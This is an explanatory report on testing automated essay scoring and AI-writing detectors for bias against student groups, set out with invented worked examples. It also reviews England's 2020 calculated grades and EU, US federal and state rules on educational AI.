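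Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four freely available detectors on school essays. One, Desklib, had a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students, while another, Radar, had 0.63 and 0.65. If recall here means the share of human-written essays that a detector correctly passed as human, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of English learners' essays and 15% of other students' essays, and Radar flagged 37% and 35%. On this reading, Radar had the smaller gap mainly because it was unreliable for both groups. The reading is uncertain because Basu and colleagues say they evaluated only human-written texts, which should make precision 100% under this definition, but they report lower figures.

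*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. The writers were all customers of one editing company. The table shows how often six of the 13 detectors tested flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
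|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they could not measure a gap between the two groups. But the author and content stayed the same in each pair, so the changes show the effect of the language. Among detectors that made many false flags, editing more than halved them for MAGE but increased them for LastDE+ and Fast-DetectGPT, so non-native phrasing does not seem to be the general cause. *Who Writes What* (2025) suggests a possible explanation. Some detectors may react to unidiomatic phrasing, while others may flag a skilled second-language writer's polished prose as machine-written.

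The choice of detector therefore matters far more than any typical gap between groups. On the same manuscripts, one detector flagged nothing and another flagged everything. The type of writing also matters. RADAR flagged 88% of these manuscripts but apparently only a little over a third of the school essays. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas of four detectors on everyday texts. Open systems flagged up to 78% of human writing, and when the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect AI text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. A university can't assume its own detector is free of this bias without testing it on the kind of work its students submit.

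Even a small gap can matter when a flag leads to an accusation. Suppose an AI detector wrongly flags 1% of the essays that native speakers write without AI and 3% of those that non-native speakers write without it. Over 20 such essays, a native speaker has an 18% chance of at least one false flag and a non-native speaker has a 46% chance, if the errors are independent. In practice, a detector that mistakes a student's style for AI writing may flag the same student repeatedly, and a teacher could easily take the repeated flags as confirmation. A plagiarism checker shows the passage a student supposedly copied, but an AI detector usually gives only a verdict and a probability, so a wrongly flagged student has no specific evidence to dispute.

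## Deciding whether a system may be used

Before test results can lead to a decision, someone has to settle how large a gap between student groups is too large for a given use. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of honest essays may be good enough to prompt a conversation with a student, but not to support a misconduct charge. It helps to set the limit before anyone sees the results, because a buyer or developer who has already spent money on a system can usually find a reason to accept its gap.

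### A release procedure

A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. State the use and the stakes. Write down which decision the output will inform, what a wrong result costs a student, and how easily someone can reverse it.
2. Name the groups, the measures and the limits in advance.
3. Test on students like those the system will score, with the same questions and the exact software that will run in practice.
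4. Measure the human process that the system would replace in the same way.
5. Decide whether to approve the system, approve it with human scoring of some responses, restrict it to a lower-stakes use, collect more data or reject it.
6. Retest after any change of model, prompt or student population.

The software condition in step 3 is easy to overlook. Madnani, Cahill and Loukina, in Yaneva and von Davier's volume, point out that the program that trains a scoring model is typically separate from the one that scores students, and different teams may maintain the two. Their list of people with a stake in the result includes engineers and testing specialists, who care about accuracy, validity and fairness, and product managers, who care about those too but also want low costs and a fast turnaround. That is a good reason not to leave step 5 to product managers alone.

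Step 4 can change the decision. Suppose a state wants a model to replace the single human rater who scores eighth-grade essays. Schools use the scores to place pupils in a writing support class. A panel of experts scores a set of test essays, and the average of their scores stands in for the true score. The state allows a gap of at most 0.10 standard deviations between English language learners and other pupils whose essays have the same true score. The figures are invented.

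| Method | Typical error (SD) | Gap for English language learners (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Model | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Average of rater and model | 0.37 | −0.08 |

The model is more accurate than the rater, but its gap exceeds the limit. The average of their scores is more accurate than either score alone if their errors are independent, and its gap is within the limit. The state would still need more than 900 language learners in the test to show with a 90% interval that the gap is within the limit. Averaging saves no money here, since a person still reads every essay, but it would in a state that now pays for two raters.

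If the human rater's gap had been −0.20, rejecting the model for a gap of −0.12 would have left language learners with the worse of the two methods. Setting a limit on the model's gap without comparing it to human raters can therefore keep a worse method in use. It is also a mistake to approve a model only because it beats the raters, since they may perform badly themselves.

### Should the limit be a fixed number?

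Many testing programmes still use the 0.10 limit on the standardized mean difference that ETS researchers proposed in 2012. A fixed limit lets buyers compare products and prevents vendors from choosing a limit that their own products happen to meet. But a fair model can fail the 0.10 limit, and the same gap does much more harm in some uses than in others. ETS's best-practice guidance on scoring written and spoken answers recommends setting limits according to the stakes.

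The harm also depends on where the cutoff falls. The table shows the effect of a model under-scoring everyone in a group by 0.10 standard deviations, assuming the group's scores follow a bell curve.

| Cutoff | Pass without the gap | Pass with the gap | Fall in the number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the group's average | 50.0% | 46.0% | 8% |
| One SD above it | 15.9% | 13.6% | 14% |
| Two SDs above it | 2.3% | 1.8% | 21% |

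For a scholarship that goes to the top 2%, the gap would cost the group about a fifth of its awards.

A tester can derive the limit on the scoring gap from the amount of harm the state will accept. If the state decides that under-scoring may cause no more than one in 100 members of any group to fail, and the cutoff is at the group's average, the gap must be below 0.025 standard deviations. Verifying a limit of 0.10 takes about 430 students in each group, but verifying a limit of 0.025 takes about 6,900, and few groups are that large. For the highest-stakes decisions, a strict enough limit will often be impossible to verify for small groups, so the practical choice is to keep human raters.

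A state or testing programme can set limits for each level of stakes and publish them before any vendor submits a system. I would prefer this to leaving the choice to each developer.

### Human scoring after a failed test

The simplest remedy for a failure is to have people score the answers that the model scores badly. In the reading assessment that Johnson and McCaffrey studied, the gaps between Asian pupils and American Indian or Alaska Native pupils on the three questions add up to 0.33 points, of which the third question accounts for 0.22. Dropping that question would remove two thirds of the total gap, but it was the only one that asked pupils to argue a case. If human raters scored it instead, the test would still assess that skill, and the model would score only the other two questions.

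People can also score only the responses where an error matters most. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the pass mark is at the average. If raters reread every essay that the model failed by 0.5 or less, they would read 17% of all essays and see nearly four fifths of those it had wrongly failed. Rereading only the failed essays doesn't correct wrongful passes, which is unfair to other students when places are limited.

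Many systems send a response to a person when the model's confidence score is low. This works for unusual responses, but a model that has learned to penalise a dialect may do so with high confidence, and the rule would then miss the errors that a subgroup test had found.

Raters should not see the machine's score before giving their own, because people tend to defer to a computer's output. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish, et al., 2024), a white paper by members of an NCME interest group, names this tendency, called automation bias, as an ethical concern. If raters merely confirm the model's score, their review costs money without protecting anyone.

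### Penalising the gap in training

Developers can also change what the training procedure rewards. Ordinary training minimises squared error. A penalised model minimises squared error plus a charge for the gap between groups:

minimise E[(T − M)²] + λd²

T is the true score, M is the machine score, and d is the difference between two groups' average machine scores for work with the same true score. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the penalty, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. A closely related constrained model minimises squared error subject to a limit on d. In 2019, Yao, Haberman and Zhang published a method of this kind, penalised best linear prediction, and applied it to three high-stakes writing tests.

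In an invented example, two equally large groups have true scores with the same average and a variance of 1. A model has two features, each equal to the true score plus random error. The first is fair and has an error variance of 1. The second has an error variance of 0.5 but averages 0.4 points lower for one group.

| λ | Weight on fair feature | Weight on biased feature | Gap (d) | True-score variance explained |
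|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Biased feature dropped | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Reducing the gap from 0.19 to 0.15 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, but removing the last 0.05 lowers it by ten. A developer who drops every suspect feature incurs the full loss of accuracy, and students in both groups get noisier scores. A better feature, if one exists, would give a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap than any row of the table.

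The choice of what to penalise matters as much as the size of the penalty. Penalising each group's average error, M − T, is easier than penalising the gap at equal true scores. But even a fair model can have unequal average errors, so this penalty would reward the model for picking up features that reveal group membership. The result could resemble Loukina's separate speech models for each language.

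### Why not adjust scores by group?

In the example, the developer could add 0.4 back to the biased feature for the affected group. This would eliminate the gap and raise accuracy to 75%, higher than in any row of the table. In theory, adjusting scores by group, or training a separate model for each group, is often the fix that loses the least accuracy.

Adjusting scores by group also requires data on each student's background, and it means that two identical essays can receive different scores. The adjustment is only right on average, so it could miss opposite errors for Hindi and Korean speakers if a form records both as "Asian". Students with mixed or unrecorded backgrounds would get whatever correction went with their entry on the form.

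In the United States, the legal objections to adjusting scores by group are strong. In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, a school would struggle to defend a race-based correction. Disability is different, because the law can require individual accommodations such as extra time or a human scorer.

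A penalised model is easier to defend legally because it uses group records only in training and then applies one formula to everyone. A court could still ask why the developer considered race at all.

### England's 2020 exam grades

A system can pass an equality check and still be unfit for use. In 2020, the British government cancelled summer exams in England because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced them with calculated grades. Ofqual used a statistical formula, not machine learning, but the formula raised the same questions as educational AI.

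Teachers submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. For each subject at each school, Ofqual's model took the school's grades from recent years and adjusted them for differences in earlier attainment between those students and the 2020 group. It then assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order. In large classes, the teachers' proposed grades did not affect the results.

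A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will perform, so Ofqual treated small groups differently. It measured group size by averaging current and past entry numbers. If the average was five or less, students received their teachers' grades. If it was between five and 15, the model blended those grades with the calculated ones. Teachers' grades were generous, with about 38% of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with 25% in 2019. Students in small classes therefore had an advantage, and small classes are more common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

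Ofqual's interim report, published with the A-level results on 13 August 2020, included an equalities analysis. The analysis grouped students by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and socio-economic status and compared each group's results with those from earlier years, both directly and in regressions that controlled for several characteristics at once. The changes since 2019 resembled those between 2018 and 2019, so Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

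But the same report also showed a wider gap between the poorest and most affluent students under the calculated grades than under the teachers' grades. The share of grades at C or above fell from 85.0% to 74.6% for the poorest students and from 89.3% to 81.0% for the most affluent, which widened the gap from 4.3 to 6.4 points. This is compatible with Ofqual's conclusion if teachers had overestimated poorer students' grades by more, but nobody could check because no one had sat the exams.

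Ofqual's equalities analysis was also unlikely to find a fault. The model reproduced each school's past results, so the gaps between broad groups were bound to be similar to those in past years. The analysis compared group averages and could not test whether students who deserved the same grade had received it. The students most at risk were strong candidates at schools with weak past results, a group the analysis did not examine. If a school had hardly ever produced an A*, even its best student was unlikely to receive one. Ofqual's trial of the model on 2019 data left out any error in teachers' rankings, because no rankings existed for that year and the trial used the order of students' actual exam marks instead.

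Calculated grades were lower than teachers' grades for 39% of A-level entries. Students lost university places and protested, and many had no clear way to show that they deserved higher grades. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, Ofqual and the government gave every student the teachers' grade unless the calculated grade was higher. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, said the calculated grades had caused anguish and damaged public confidence, and later told Members of Parliament that the basic mistake had been to think the public would ever accept them. No subgroup statistic prompted the withdrawal. The system failed at the first step of the release procedure, because a formula that predicts a school's results reasonably well is not a fair basis for deciding one student's future.

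### What the European Union will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person can access, and detecting cheating during tests (Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*). The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use.

The same technology may or may not be high-risk, depending on how a school uses it. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a system that proposes grades for work counting towards a final mark is high-risk, as is a learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide those marks. A pronunciation tool that only gives the student feedback is not high-risk, and neither is software that checks homework for plagiarism against a database. On that reasoning, a detector of AI-written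 homework would probably also fall outside the high-risk category for detecting cheating, even though a false flag can lead to a misconduct case. The Commission's examples include tools that place students in courses or in special education, but no dropout-warning system.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for education and lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay. By October, the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

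From that date, the European Commission's *Article 10* will require developers to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also reflect the setting of use, so essays by American pupils would be weak evidence for a system that scores pupils in Portugal. The article places particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which would include a scoring model retrained on its own scores.

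The Act is vaguer about accuracy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions must state the level of accuracy and the measures developers used. Under Article 13 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the instructions should also report performance for specific groups where appropriate. None of these articles specifies a statistic or a maximum gap. The 2024 text also lets developers of educational systems certify their own compliance without an outside examiner.

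The July amendment removes one obstacle to testing. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. According to its recitals, the permission should apply early enough for developers to test before the high-risk rules take effect. A Dutch school or a French exam board may therefore have a legal way to process ethnicity data for a bias test, though it still has to show that less sensitive data would not be enough.

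### American civil rights law

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to test an educational AI system on subgroups before selling it. Until 2026, schools had an indirect reason to test. The Education Department's rules under Title VI prohibited disparate impact, meaning neutrally worded policies that harm one racial or national-origin group more than others without adequate justification. A scoring model that marked down one ethnic group could have led to a federal investigation even if nobody had intended the disparity. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had barred private individuals from suing under those rules, so enforcement depended on federal agencies.

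That enforcement has now largely ended. An executive order of April 2025 called for ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", Education Week reports. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI provisions that December, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). The U.S. Department of Education repealed its own on 23 July 2026, arguing that they had let demographic data alone establish a violation and had pushed schools into racial balancing. The change took effect immediately, without public comment. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that 60 civil rights and education groups condemned it, arguing that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts had recognised the standard for decades.

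The Justice and Education Departments then withdrew seven civil rights guidance documents. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported in November that these included protections for English learners. On 3 December, the Education Department rescinded another 118 documents. One was Biden-era guidance on AI bias, according to Klein's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026). Knott's *ED Rescinds "Outdated" Guidance Docs* (2026) quotes Education Secretary Linda McMahon's statement that the department "will no longer rely on those documents" as its interpretation of the law or its enforcement position.

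The guidance never required a test, and withdrawing it does not repeal any statute. Title VI still prohibits intentional discrimination, so a school could not lawfully instruct a model to score by race. Federal disability law still applies, as does a 1974 statute that requires schools to act to overcome language barriers. Schools have lost the department's explanation of how these laws apply to AI, and most of the federal pressure to look for unintended harm.

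Some decision-makers may now hesitate to test for differences across student groups at all. *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) reports that one of the withdrawn documents explained how Title VI permitted investigations of racial disparities in schools. *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026) says the administration regards examining different outcomes by group as itself racial discrimination.

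A subgroup test of a scoring model is easier to defend than that description suggests. It compares the scores the model gives to equally good work by students of different races, rather than outcomes such as pass rates. This checks whether the model treats students alike whatever their race, which is the principle the administration says it is enforcing. If the school fixes a fault by changing a feature for everyone, no student's score depends on race. Nobody has yet tested this argument in court, and a cautious district would take legal advice first.

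### State laws

Colorado's AI law of 2024 came closest to a testing requirement. As passed, it covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions about education enrolment or opportunities, and it counts limited English proficiency among the protected characteristics. Developers must document how they evaluated a system for discrimination. Organisations that use one must assess its impact, including the risk of discrimination and the measures of performance, every year and after any substantial modification. The law does not specify a statistic, sample size or limit. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and kept its duties under review, so districts and vendors should check the current text before relying on these terms. A federal executive order of December 2025 criticised the law by name and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

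Other states regulate how schools use AI without asking for evidence that it works equally well for all student groups. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, reports that Oklahoma requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom and bars any AI tool from being the primary basis for a grade or for promoting or holding back a student. These rules limit the damage a biased model can do, but reviewing essays one at a time is unlikely to reveal a gap between groups.

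| Rule | Testing by subgroup | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Examine data for bias; report performance for specific groups where appropriate | None |
| Title VI, as now enforced | None | None |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Assess and document the risk of discrimination | None |
| Oklahoma's law | None; limits AI's role in grading decisions | None |

In practice, the most specific tests come from professional guidance and the contracts of large testing programmes. Texas's report on its spring 2024 tests goes further than any of these laws requires. Its comparison by student group used roughly 969,000 responses, so even a group that makes up 1% of pupils would contribute about 9,700, or about 320 for each of 30 questions. That is enough to estimate a gap to within about 0.08 standard deviations. Few buyers could match this, but any large programme could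 publish the same things for each group: the number of responses, the gap at the same level of achievement, and its confidence interval.

### Mandatory tests before purchase

Knox, a former specialist on child exploitation at the Education Department, argues that no district should buy an AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children until it has passed a bias test. Most districts already check whether a product protects children's data, and Knox would add the bias test to that check. An evaluator would give the tool pieces of student work that differ only in the student's name and in the background or speech patterns the writing suggests. The evaluator would also look for stereotypes in what the tool teaches. A tool that failed would lose its eligibility.

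The best argument for making such tests compulsory is that vendors have little commercial reason to run them. A district cannot see a subgroup gap in a sales demonstration, and a vendor that tests for one may find a problem that makes its product harder to sell. The district also has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Once it has trained its teachers and moved its records, switching is harder, and any delay harms students.

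Knox's test would miss important faults, however. Johnson and McCaffrey's letter-pair model would have passed the name swap. Knox also cites a study in which an AI grader gave Black students' essays lower scores than Asian students' essays, reproducing a gap in the human scores. That grader might also pass an identity-cue test. A purchase test for scoring tools needs to compare their scores with good human ratings as well as alter names.

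Showing that gaps are small in 20 groups takes up to 17,600 responses, fewer if students belong to several groups. With two human ratings per response, at an assumed $3 a rating, the test would cost up to about $106,000. A large vendor can pay that once, but a small one may not be able to. A requirement that only the biggest companies can meet could leave schools with fewer and more expensive products. It would make no sense for every district to repeat the test, since a state, or several states together, could run it once and share the results.

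Lack of access to data is a harder objection, because vendors seldom have students' records and districts may not share them freely. Public collections such as PERSUADE avoid this problem, but a language model may have seen those essays and their scores in training and so do better on them than it would on new essays. A state testing agency is also in the best position to solve this, because it can keep a secret set of recent responses with the students' characteristics, run each product on it, and release only the results.

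I think the most serious objection to certification is that it can give false assurance. A certificate shows only that one version of a product, with one prompt, passed one test on one set of students. A district whose pupils speak different languages, or a teacher who types a different prompt, is using something that nobody has tested. Small groups make false assurance more likely if "no significant difference" counts as a pass. These are reasons to limit the certificate to a stated version and stated uses and groups, and to allow "insufficient information" as a verdict. They are weaker reasons for having no test, since a buyer knows even less about an untested product. I would start with tools that affect grades, placement or discipline, where a missed gap does most harm, and use a simpler check for practice tools.

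### Monitoring after release

When a vendor updates a model, the tester can retest it without new human ratings by running the old and new versions on the same stored responses and comparing the changes in score by group. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.95, a group of 200 students gives a margin of error of about ±0.04 standard deviations for its average change. The comparison shows whether the update raised or lowered a group's scores, but not whether the old scores were right. It works only if the vendor announces its updates, so a contract should require notice and let the buyer stay on the tested version until the retest is complete.

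When the student population changes, testers need new human ratings, because stored responses cannot represent the new students. They can get these ratings by having people score a continuing random sample of responses, as in Texas. The sample should include extra responses from small groups, which testers can weight back to their true share when calculating overall results.

Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for that sample. Parents who know the school system and speak its language are more likely to appeal, so a group that the model scores badly may produce few complaints. Appeals can still expose faults that no one thought to test for, as in the case of the French candidate whose keyboard put an accent on every "e".

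The release decision should also name the result that would stop the system, the person with the authority to stop it, and the raters who would take over. It should cover scores already issued, because a programme that discovers a gap in March may have used the model since September. The programme can rescore students' responses only if it has kept them.
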